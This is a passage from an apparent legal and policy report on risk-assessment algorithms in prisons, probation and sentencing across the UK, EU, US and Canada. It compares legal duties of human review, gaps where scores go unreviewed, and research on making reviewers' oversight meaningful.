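The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, concerned a threshold. The government could give grants for industrial equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the minister's refusal to give the company a grant because he had listened to its case. Lord Reid said that an authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided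 it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

In 2001 the Court of Appeal ruled on a prison age cut-off in a case brought by two mothers known as P and Q. The Prison Service allowed some women to keep their babies with them, but only until the child was 18 months old. The court accepted that the service could have such a policy but held that the service could not insist on separation at 18 months in every case, because the policy was supposed to promote children's welfare and separation also interfered with family life. P lost her appeal, but Q won hers because her child's circumstances might have justified an exception.

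For Lee, this means HMPPS can set a cut-off of 50% for a programme and normally refuse people who score 49%. But if it has discretion over places, it cannot refuse to hear why his case is different. He might have evidence that the score counts someone else's conviction, or that a psychologist thinks the course would address the cause of his violence. The official must consider this evidence but may still turn him down. The override route in the Effective Proposal Framework helps the Probation Service meet this duty, as long as managers do not automatically reject every request.

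The rule can therefore protect someone when data protection law does not. If an official read Lee's whole file, the decision would not be solely automated. It would still be unlawful if the official then refused even to consider an exception because "the policy is 50%".

The rule has no effect where legislation leaves no discretion. If Parliament copied Louisiana and made a low score a condition of parole, the Parole Board would have no power to make exceptions, and a court could not fault it for making none. Louisiana's requirement is binding because the legislature put it in an Act. A similar requirement in an HMPPS policy document would be easier to challenge.

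The remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Applicants must act promptly and normally within three months. If Lee won, the court would usually cancel the decision and tell the authority to decide again. The authority could then consider his evidence properly and still reach the same result.

### Wisconsin's written warnings

In the United States, most legal limits on risk scores at sentencing come from state courts and legislatures. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS. Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because its developer kept the method secret and he could not check its accuracy.

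The court rejected his claim but restricted how judges can use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also cannot be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

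- the developer treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups at high risk, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

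The limits on how judges may use risk scores are hard to apply. A Wisconsin judge may consider a high score when deciding whether Lee could be supervised safely in the community. If the judge decides he could not, the likely alternative is prison, although the judge is not supposed to imprison him because of the score. The duty to give independent reasons for the sentence is meant to separate the permitted use from the prohibited one, but a judge can usually find another reason in the file, such as a long criminal record, that was already counted in the score.

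The warnings call for caution but do not specify how much a judge should discount a particular score. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether such warnings affect decisions. A defendant can enforce the rules by appealing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the Wisconsin decision still binds lower courts in that state, but not courts in other states.

### Virginia's requirement of a human decision-maker

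Virginia's law covers more kinds of decisions than Wisconsin's. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, applies to decisions on pretrial release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. The judge or other official responsible for the decision must make it, and no decision can go ahead "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

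The definition of a tool is much broader than the AI Act's. It includes any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, so a simple points formula almost certainly counts. One Virginia officer admitted to Riley that they would "play with" the inputs to a pretrial tool. That tool is also covered if software calculates its result.

The law came out of a compromise. Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill to the legislature with a recommendation on human oversight, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) in the JCR, a magazine for court reporters. An earlier version would have barred officials from basing a decision solely on a tool's output, but the final text leaves out that wording. A parole official who adopts a recommendation without considering anything else would have violated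 the earlier version, but might comply with the final one because a person still makes the decision.

A court could still interpret "made by" as requiring real judgement, since the law would otherwise achieve little. But the law has no equivalent of the UK's test of meaningful involvement and does not require officials to record their reasons.

The use of a recommendation is also subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law". This confirms that a defendant can object to a score in court or on appeal, but it doesn't create a new kind of appeal. A prisoner who wants to challenge a decision about a rehabilitation course has to find an existing procedure that allows it. The section doesn't name a regulator or set a penalty.

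### Instructions to government agencies in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, an AI policy that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies special rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. Certain law-enforcement uses, including risk assessments of individuals, are presumed to be high-impact.

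Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct the agency's essential work.

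The policy covers the executive branch, which includes the Federal Bureau of Prisons. If the bureau's PATTERN tool meets the federal definition of AI, the policy should apply to it, because a prisoner's risk band decides whether they can use time credits without a warden's approval. Federal probation officers work for the courts, so the policy does not cover their risk assessment, the PCRA. It does not cover state prisons or state courts either. The budget office oversees compliance. A prisoner generally cannot sue an agency just for ignoring the memorandum, because it is an instruction from one part of government to another. A later administration can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

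Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 and has amended since, is more precise about when a person must decide. It covers systems that either help or replace federal officials in making administrative decisions, whether or not the systems use AI. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a human must make the final decision.

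This approach links the amount of human involvement to the harm a mistake could do. As under Virginia's law, though, a department can comply even if the final decision-maker almost always agrees with the system. Departments must also explain decisions, tell people how to challenge them, test for bias and monitor results. The Treasury Board can act against a department that does not comply, and a person affected can challenge the decision in the same ways as any other federal decision.

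The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The Custody Rating Scale, which recommends security levels for federal prisoners, is much older, so the directive probably does not cover it unless the prison service replaces it.

Canadian prisoners can also bring a legal challenge based on accuracy. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged psychological and risk tools that the prison service had not validated for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. The duty applies to the tool, so the service cannot meet it just by having an officer review each score.

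### The Council of Europe's recommendation for prisons and probation

Almost all the rules described so far apply to many kinds of decision or to the whole criminal justice system. In October 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a recommendation specifically on AI in prisons and probation. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and its 46 member states include the UK.

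The recommendation advises governments to use AI to support staff and not to replace human contact, which it treats as central to rehabilitation. It calls for clear legal grounds, checks for bias and ways to complain, and for people to be able to obtain human review of decisions that affect their rights. The recommendation applies to the companies that develop these tools as well as the services that use them.

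Recommendations of this kind do not bind member states, and a prisoner cannot bring a case for breach of one. Lawyers can still cite them, and the European Court of Human Rights often refers to the Council's older prison rules when it decides whether a state has treated prisoners lawfully. Governments can also write the standards into their own policies.

### Trigger, duty and remedy in each rule

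| Rule | What triggers it | Duty | Remedy or enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A solely automated decision with an adverse legal or significant effect | Do not make it unless a law authorises it and gives a right to human intervention | Data protection authority; courts | In force through national laws |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a score on which someone "draws strongly" | Rely on a permitted exception and provide its safeguards | Data protection authority; courts | In force; wider GDPR changes under negotiation |
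| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An AI system for a listed high-risk purpose, even if a person decides | Enable trained people to understand, question and override it; monitor its use | National regulator; fines where national law allows them | From 2 December 2027; by 2 August 2030 for unchanged older systems used by public authorities |
| UK *Data Protection Act 2018*, sections 50A–50D | A significant adverse decision without meaningful human involvement | Provide information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest it, or reconsider it under the exemption | ICO; courts | In force since 5 February 2026 |
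| English rule against fettering discretion | A public body with discretion applies a policy too rigidly | Consider whether the individual case justifies an exception | Judicial review | In force |
| *State v. Loomis* | A COMPAS score in a Wisconsin pre-sentence report | Include the warnings; give independent reasons for the sentence | Appeal | In force in Wisconsin |
| Virginia's 2025 law | A criminal justice decision | The responsible official must make it | Existing objections and appeals | In force since 1 July 2025 |
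| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in a federal executive agency | Test, monitor and oversee the system; offer human review where appropriate | Budget office; generally no right to sue | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or assists a federal administrative decision | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Treasury Board; ordinary challenges to the decision | In force for systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 |
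| Council of Europe recommendation | AI in prisons and probation | Support staff instead of replacing them; offer human review | None directly | Adopted October 2024; not binding |

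## Where no duty to review applies

Agencies often answer concerns about a risk score by saying that a person makes the final decision. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials looked harder at applicants with higher ratings. When two organisations challenged the software as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024). The Home Office agreed to stop using the software before a court heard the case.

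The Probation Service similarly says that its Effective Proposal Framework has "humans at the beginning, making the rules, and humans at its end". But the officials who set the criteria never meet Lee, and the probation officer who meets him cannot change the criteria.

The agencies' argument has four steps:

1. A person makes the final decision.
2. The decision is therefore not automated.
3. Special safeguards apply only to automated decisions.
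4. The agency therefore owes the person no special safeguards.

Step 1 is false in Louisiana, where a TIGER score can rule out parole without anyone considering the case. Step 1 is true when a judge sentences Lee, but an eligibility rule may already have removed a course from the options the judge sees. Step 2 is false if an official relies so heavily on a score that the score is in effect the decision, as the EU's top court held in the SCHUFA case.

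Step 3 depends on the law in question. The EU's AI Act will apply to listed tools even when a person makes the decision, and the English rule against rigid policies already applies to human decisions. Ordinary data protection duties also remain. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?*, guidance that the regulator is revising, says that when human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules, organisations still need a lawful basis and must follow the general data protection principles. The law-enforcement rules that cover prisons contain similar principles, including accuracy.

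The argument therefore holds in fewer cases than agencies suggest. Even so, five gaps in the review rules allow a score to affect what happens to someone who has no effective right to have a person review it.

### When legislation makes the score binding

In Louisiana, a score can rule out parole without a person making that decision, and the corrections department has no duty to review the result.

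Adding a right to human review might achieve little. Suppose Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind 70-year-old whose hearing officials cancelled, could ask someone to review his moderate rating, but the law still required a low one. The reviewer could check that the software had used the right age and criminal record, but could not consider his blindness or drug treatment. Review would help only people with errors in their records. To close the gap, the legislature would have to let someone depart from a correct score.

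### When review exists only on paper

Review is nominal when it exists on paper but rarely could or does change the result. An agency that can present an official's signature as human involvement may avoid the limits on solely automated decisions. Green reports that many jurisdictions outside the EU have copied or proposed to copy these limits from the GDPR.

To prevent this, EU and UK law require the human involvement to be meaningful, but the person affected may struggle to prove that it was not. The GDPR entitles people to know when they face a solely automated decision and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Someone who suspects that an official approved a score without thinking needs such information to prove it, but the agency can refuse to provide it on the ground that an official made the decision, so it was not solely automated. Palmiotto notes that the Law Enforcement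 Directive sets lower transparency standards than the GDPR, so a prisoner may get even less information.

Official assurances can also conflate the use of other information with human judgment. HMPPS states that staff using its Violence in Prisons Estimator take no punitive or automated decisions "solely on the basis of the tool's estimates". This means the estimate is never the only information used, but it does not show how much an official contributes. Software could combine the estimate with ten other facts and produce a recommendation that staff almost always approve. HMPPS also says that a person always takes part, but not how often that person disagrees.

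*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can still count as solely automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act, because those duties concern how they design and organise the system. A prison could train every officer and warn them all about automation bias, and an officer could still confirm Lee's category without opening his file.

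### People screened out before anyone looks

In a hypothetical probation service, software scores 1,000 people and sends the files of the 400 above a cut-off to an officer. The officer reads each file carefully and offers 200 of the people a place on a course. Software alone turns away the 600 below the cut-off, and no officer sees their files. The service can still truthfully say that a person made every offer.

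Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analyse processes like this one, in which automated and human stages follow one another. They identify five difficulties in applying the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, which Mireille Hildebrandt sets out in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. In the invented example, they would look like this:

- **Some people get no human input.** The officer's careful work protects the 400 but does nothing for the 600.
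- **The location of the decision is unclear.** It could be the software's cut-off, the officer's offer or a later court order.
- **The law does not say whose loss counts.** Missing the course might seriously harm one person and make no difference to another who would have refused a place.
- **An early stage can rule out later outcomes.** The officer cannot offer a place to someone whose name never arrives.
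- **Attention goes to the last stage.** An inspector who watches the officer at work may conclude that the process is sound.

Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. The SCHUFA judgment has since helped to establish which step counts as the decision. Software fairly clearly made the decision for the 600, but it is harder to tell whether losing the chance of a course affects them significantly. A prisoner who needs the course to persuade the Parole Board has a much better argument than someone who has already been released.

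A real rule in England and Wales may have a similar effect. According to the Prison Reform Trust, prison staff do not have to complete a first OASys assessment for most people with 10 months or less to serve at sentencing, unless the person needs one to move to an open prison. The exceptions are people who have a high risk of serious harm, have a high score for serious reoffending, or are managed under the public protection arrangements run jointly by police, prisons and probation. Their community probation officer should assess them within four weeks.

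Suppose Lee has nine months to serve, a medium risk of harm and a serious reoffending score of 2%, and the public protection arrangements do not cover him. Prison staff do not have to assess his drinking. The needs test for Building Choices uses OASys data, so unless someone assessed him earlier, he may have no needs score and no way to show that he qualifies. He also has no decision to challenge, because no official has refused him a place.

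### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

The AI Act's oversight duties will cover a risk tool only if it counts as AI. The Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec does, but that three tools for assessing men suspected or convicted of sexual offences do not. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?") that both findings are open to dispute.

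The Inspectorate and the probation service agreed that OxRec does not keep learning after installation. It can still count as an AI system, because the Act says only that such a system *may* adapt. The two bodies disagreed about whether OxRec "infers" how to produce its output. The Inspectorate pointed out that developers had trained it on records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, labelled by whether and when each one reoffended. The developers used Cox regression to work out how the recorded facts related to reoffending. The Inspectorate considered this supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes.

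A statistician devised Cox regression in the 1970s to study patients' survival. Its users choose which facts to include and how to combine them, and the calculation only finds the weights. Training a neural network might also reveal a pattern that nobody specified, such as that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could decide that only methods of that kind "infer", which would leave OxRec outside the Act.

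But computer scientists also call some equally simple methods machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues give the example of naive Bayes, a common method in spam filters, which also only estimates weights within a fixed structure. They prefer to distinguish methods by purpose, since statisticians traditionally build models to test explanations, while machine learning is used to predict new cases. OxRec predicts new cases, and the Act lists predictions as a typical output of AI.

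The European Commission's guidance excludes very basic predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines several facts and is too complex for that exception. The Inspectorate's conclusion about OxRec is more persuasive. However, the guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Inspectorate's conclusion about the other three tools is weaker. It excluded them because people had devised their scoring rules. But those people relied on statistical research, and the exemption for rules written by humans seems to be meant for software that sorts or filters a database. Oddly, if staff can fill in a tool by hand, the paper version would fall outside the Act even with the same questions and points, because it is not a "machine-based system".

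Bijlsma and colleagues argue that a broad definition could turn the Act into a law on statistics, with unintended effects on education, finance and medicine. They say a narrow one would exclude scores that can affect a person's freedom, even though the Act lists that use as high-risk.

England has a similar dispute. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write that OASys does not incorporate AI, but their list of AI technologies includes statistical prediction models, and OASys contains several. The OASys predictors would be AI under the Dutch inspectorate's reasoning, because analysts derived their weights from past cases.

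The AI Act does not apply in England, and the UK's rules on automated decisions also cover simple formulas, so labelling a tool AI has less legal effect there. The label could still affect policy. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues recommend a mandatory checklist before probation adopts an AI tool. If officials accept that OASys is not AI, the checklist might not cover an updated version of it, even though Statewatch reports that staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week in January 2025.

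Hildebrandt warned that laws covering only systems that learn from data leave the same gap, because they exclude decision-support software that follows fixed rules. The UK government's transparency scheme avoids this gap. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, whether a department must publish a record depends on how a tool affects decisions and the public. The Effective Proposal Framework has a record even though it only matches people against fixed criteria.

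### When only disagreement needs a reason

The Effective Proposal Framework requires a written reason when a practitioner departs from its shortlist, but apparently none when they follow it. Following the shortlist is therefore quicker, and it may also be safer for the practitioner. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues suggest that staff could feel constrained by a tool's output, especially in high-risk cases, because departing from it might expose them to criticism from their organisation or the public.

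The rule also affects what Lee can challenge. If he narrowly misses the criteria for a course and his officer leaves it out, there may be no record of whether the officer considered an exception. Lee then has the least evidence for challenging the decisions that the software influenced most.

The Probation Service analyses which shortlisted options staff choose, nationally and locally. This analysis could reveal that officers in one area never propose alcohol treatment, but not whether Lee's officer thought about his case.

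Prison staff have a broader duty when they set a security category. HMPPS's *Security Categorisation Policy Framework* (2025) requires prisons to make sure prisoners understand the reasons for a decision, whether or not staff followed the software. An officer could still repeat the software's reasons without weighing them, but the prisoner could at least dispute them.

### Whether people can see, correct and challenge their scores

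A right to review is of little use to people who do not know that a score affected them, cannot correct the facts behind it or can challenge only the official who used it. The answers differ across the five gaps:

| Gap and example | Is the person told? | Can they correct the data? | Can they challenge the score itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding score: Louisiana parole | Alexander received a letter | Unclear | Probably only by going to court |
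| Nominal review: security categories in England and Wales | Yes, with a copy of the assessment on request | Yes, through a complaint | Only as part of a complaint about the category |
| Early screening: short prison sentences in England and Wales | Unclear | Difficult if no assessment exists | There may be no decision to challenge |
| Formula not classed as AI: OASys | Yes, except for sensitive information | In principle, but prisoners report failing | Through a general complaint |
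| Unexplained agreement: Effective Proposal Framework | They can learn the proposal, but perhaps not the shortlist | Unclear | Complaints go to the practitioner's judgement |

The rules for security categories are the strongest of these. A prisoner can send in comments before a scheduled review and must get a copy of the assessment within three working days of asking. They normally have 28 days to complain about the result. A manager can order a new decision if staff relied on incorrect facts, overlooked relevant information or did not follow the policy, or for any other reason the manager thinks appropriate. Someone more senior than the original decision-maker usually makes the new decision.

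Prisons can withhold intelligence reports from prisoners, such as a tip that someone is dealing drugs. If the information is critical to the decision, staff must describe it in enough detail for the prisoner to respond. The Prison Reform Trust doubts that this is enough. It says intelligence about minority ethnic and Muslim men may reflect conscious or unconscious bias, and that prisoners cannot effectively challenge it.

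Prisoners can also read most of their OASys assessment, but it is harder to get it changed. People in prison told Statewatch that their assessments listed the wrong offences, attributed a co-defendant's details to them or called them gang members without evidence. One man challenged an increase in his risk score, and staff accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct in prison that resembles the original crime. These accounts, collected by a campaign group, cannot show how common such errors are, but the Prison Reform Trust hears of similar problems through its advice service. It wants an independent body with the power to order prisons to remove false data, and a full review of any decision that relied on that data.

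None of the appeal routes in the UK's transparency records is for challenging a score itself. The Probation Service writes that a complaint "would not be directed at the EPF tool itself", because the practitioner makes the decision. When asked about appeals against its violence estimate, HMPPS likewise says that the estimate is never the only source and lists ways to contest the resulting decision. These routes could help a prisoner whose record contains someone else's assault, but they would do little for one whose score came from a faulty formula, such as OxRec's.

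People can learn from a published record that a tool exists, which visa applicants did not know about the Home Office's software before 2020. Lee would still not learn from the record that the tool affected him. The Prison Reform Trust therefore asks prisons to inform people, in simple language, whenever an algorithm contributes to a decision about them.

### The case for applying a cut-off without review

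Prisons used cut-offs long before they had risk scores, and some of those rules leave staff no choice. Prisoners serving fixed sentences generally cannot move to an open prison until they are within five years of release. Prisoners facing deportation cannot move to one once they have no appeal left. People convicted of certain terrorist offences are presumed unsuitable unless there are exceptional circumstances. Such rules are predictable, and a prisoner can usually check whether they apply.

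However, these older rules contain protections that Louisiana's lacks. The ban for people facing deportation takes effect only after they have had the chance to appeal the deportation order, and the terrorism rule allows exceptions. A rule based on the years until release is also easier for prisoners to check, because they can count the years but cannot easily tell whether a score of 52% should have been 49%.

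Supporters of scores can also argue that treating similar people alike is a form of fairness. Peter Dawson, then director of the Prison Reform Trust, told a UK parliamentary committee that the old paper-based system for setting security categories relied heavily on human judgement, was hard to examine and was hard for prisoners to challenge. Removing the software would not by itself give anyone a better right to review. More discretion could also widen disparities, as it did when Canadian staff raised Indigenous women's security levels and when New York judges set aside release recommendations.

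According to the Prison Reform Trust, the prison service's own equality analysis found that ethnic and religious disparities had increased slightly, and that the digital categorisation tool did not seem to have caused the increase but had not reduced the disparities either. If biased intelligence reports account for part of these disparities, software that treats every report alike will reproduce them.

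The remaining objection is that review takes staff time. Before HMPPS had its violence estimator, staff gathered figures from several screens and often had no time to do this for every prisoner, so they could miss people at higher risk. Screening by score may therefore replace an incomplete search, not a careful review of everyone. But review does not always take much time. Ten extra minutes on each of the 133,000 security category decisions a year would take about 22,000 hours, or the work of roughly 14 full-time staff. An extra hour on each would take the work of more than 80 full-time staff.

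These arguments justify some cut-offs but not nominal review, in which an official approves every recommendation, because that takes time and adds no judgement. If software applies a rule better than staff do, an agency can say openly that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards that go with automated decisions.

Early screening is easier to defend when staff are short of time, provided that people know about it and can ask someone to look at their case. Otherwise the gap in review remains, because staff can save time on most cases without hiding the screening from the people it excludes. A legislature can also reasonably choose a binding cut-off for some purposes, but neither consistency nor cost justifies preventing a person from having a false conviction removed from their file and their score recalculated.

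The case for cut-offs does not depend on whether a formula counts as AI, so that gap remains too. The worry about regulating all of statistics is a reason to define the covered decisions narrowly. Virginia does this by naming stages of criminal justice and covering any algorithm used in them.

The opposing case is most convincing against requiring staff to give reasons for agreeing with a score. Staff who had to justify every routine approval would probably paste in standard phrases, and the prisoner would learn nothing. The case is much less convincing when following the score denies someone a course, a lower security level or a hearing, because that is when the person most needs to know why nobody made an exception.

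## What makes review meaningful

Review is meaningful if the reviewer can change a wrong result and has a fair chance of noticing it. Nobody can judge this from a signature, but an inspector could check five conditions:

| Condition | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Whether the reviewer's decision replaces the score wherever the score counts |
| Information the score lacks | Which documents or people the reviewer consulted that the software did not use |
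| Time | Minutes spent on each case, from the software's logs |
| Competence | How many planted errors the reviewer finds |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Whether staff who depart from scores face extra paperwork, worse appraisals or blame |

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. In Catalonia, prison staff can lower the risk level that a tool called RisCanvi calculates for a prisoner. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites reports that prosecutors then used the original high score to oppose parole. Staff had given reasons for each change, but the original score remained available.

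Having no real power also seems to change how people see their own role. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable than those who had a meaningful choice, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

Reviewers can add something when they have information from outside the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes another study of Allegheny County's child welfare staff. Staff reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9% by looking at the whole case.

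Staff can be penalized for disagreeing with a tool without being reprimanded. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that people followed a tool's advice on bail more when they were paid to follow it. Paying them for accuracy did not make them respond more to the advice. If small rewards for agreement have this effect, a form that staff must fill in only when they disagree could too.

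A reviewer who meets all five conditions could still miss a fault like OxRec's swapped formulas, so the agency also has to test the software.

### Four conditions from research, and what regulators ask for

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective only if they have:

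- **causal power**: some action of theirs would prevent the harm
- **epistemic access**: they know enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it
- **self-control**: they can choose that action and carry it out
- **fitting intentions**: they want to do the job properly

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has the power, knowledge and freedom to change a result is morally responsible for it. An agency that wants to hold an officer responsible for approving a bad score must therefore have given that officer all three. This requirement is a useful test of Green's complaint that oversight shifts blame to front-line staff.

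The four conditions leave out competence and time because both are means of meeting them. A competent reviewer is more likely to meet the conditions, and a reviewer with only a few seconds per case cannot learn enough about each one. An inspector still needs to check competence and time, because training and minutes spent are easier to measure than what a reviewer knew.

The five conditions also have a weakness when compared with the four. A reviewer with time, power and no fear of blame may still not care about the prisoner, or may have other duties that conflict with the review. For example, a manager who must reduce probation's workload has a reason to find people ineligible for supervision or courses. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. An agency can reduce it by giving the review to someone without a workload target.

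*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the reviewer's job and recommends work that is stimulating, leaves room for autonomy and feels worthwhile. Confirming hundreds of similar recommendations a week has none of these qualities.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, reached similar conclusions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the EDPS advises that operators should be able to override a decision, act independently "without fear of repercussions" and get the information they need to evaluate the system. The EDPS also considers operators' intentions and expertise.

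In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) added in a checklist that oversight should be proportionate to the risk. The oversight process should be formal and robust where data processing could seriously affect people's rights, while a lighter one may be enough elsewhere. The organisation should define and document the process and support it with training. The checklist is for EU institutions, though the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to other organisations. The Dutch data protection authority also published guidance on meaningful intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

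A prison service that accepts all this advice still has to decide what its reviewers should do differently. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on algorithms in public benefits, found little research on which forms of oversight work or what training reviewers need.

### Where researchers have tested each design choice

No published trial appears to have tested any of the following choices in a working court, prison or probation service. Some are already in use, but that does not show that they work.

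| Design choice | Use in criminal justice | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the score | Unclear | Laboratory experiments, with mixed results |
| Written warnings | Wisconsin sentencing reports | Simulated bail decisions by members of the public |
| Reasons for agreement as well as departure | Partly, for security categories in England and Wales | Laboratory experiments on other tasks |
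| Show uncertainty | Partly, for the violence estimate in the same prisons | Laboratory experiments and other fields |
| Mandatory review near the cut-off | No known example | Indirect, from Catalan prison records |
| Second reviewer for upward overrides | US federal probation, as part of a rule for all overrides | Records, with no comparison group |
| Test cases with known errors | No known example | Training experiments in other fields |
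| Published override rates | Occasional audits and research | None |
| Independent appeal | Some complaints about security categories | None on whether it corrects scores |

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees "high risk" first may look for facts that fit it. If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the score, the score can't influence that judgement, and the agency can see whether they later changed their minds. If Lee's officer writes "low", sees "medium" and then settles on "medium", the agency can count that as a case in which the score probably changed the decision.

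In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think harder before they accepted a computer's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 participants, people accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply given explanations of the suggestions. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average.

The method has done worse on a task closer to criminal justice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, especially among people who were less fond of effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that such designs worsen automation bias, and that doctors can suffer from "alert fatigue".

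The laboratory evidence is too mixed to conclude that recording reviewers' first judgements, before they see the score, improves decisions. The stronger reason to record them is that an agency can then measure how much the score influences reviewers, even if their accuracy doesn't improve.

Recording a first judgement takes time and causes some irritation. If it took five minutes, it would add about 11,000 hours a year across the 133,000 security category decisions in England and Wales. An agency could reduce the extra work by requiring it for only a random sample of decisions. Officers would also have to record their judgement before filling in the tool's questions, since they may guess the result while answering them.

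### Testing Wisconsin's written warnings

Wisconsin's warnings about COMPAS are supposed to make judges give a score less weight when it deserves less. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether this works.

The researchers gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 real cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants did not get better at identifying who reoffended.

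Engel and Grgić-Hlača then put the warnings into plain language and told participants that the predictions were not very accurate. They also let participants see the prediction without first making their own decision, and included more cases of violent crime. None of these changes made the warnings affect bail decisions.

Participants responded more when they received feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. They then followed the advice less often, but were more likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth. The warnings made them more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad.

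Judges have more training than these participants and decide sentences under different rules, so the results do not prove that Wisconsin's warnings are useless to judges. The results are still consistent with a basic problem with general warnings, which is that the same text accompanies every score, right or wrong. Warnings about the individual case, like those HMPPS displays with its violence estimate, could be more useful, but HMPPS does not appear to have published a test of whether staff use them well.

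Written warnings are easy to add, but a court may accept a weak tool because the warnings seem to have dealt with its weaknesses.

### Asking for reasons when staff agree

Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may leave a bad result in place if they know that overriding it means filing a report, particularly if they doubt they could explain their decision well. Asking for reasons whether they accept or override the result would remove that incentive to agree.

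The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The most effective designs were often the most frustrating for participants.

An agency could discourage standard phrases by asking staff which relevant fact the score leaves out and why that fact did not change the result. This is hard to answer without opening the file. The agency could ask the question only for decisions that deny someone something, and check how often staff pasted in identical text.

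### Showing that a score is uncertain

A score of 40% already reflects uncertainty about whether Lee will reoffend. A range such as 34% to 46% shows a second uncertainty, about whether 40% is the right figure for people like him. If the cut-off is 42%, the reviewer can see from the range that the tool cannot reliably place Lee on either side of it.

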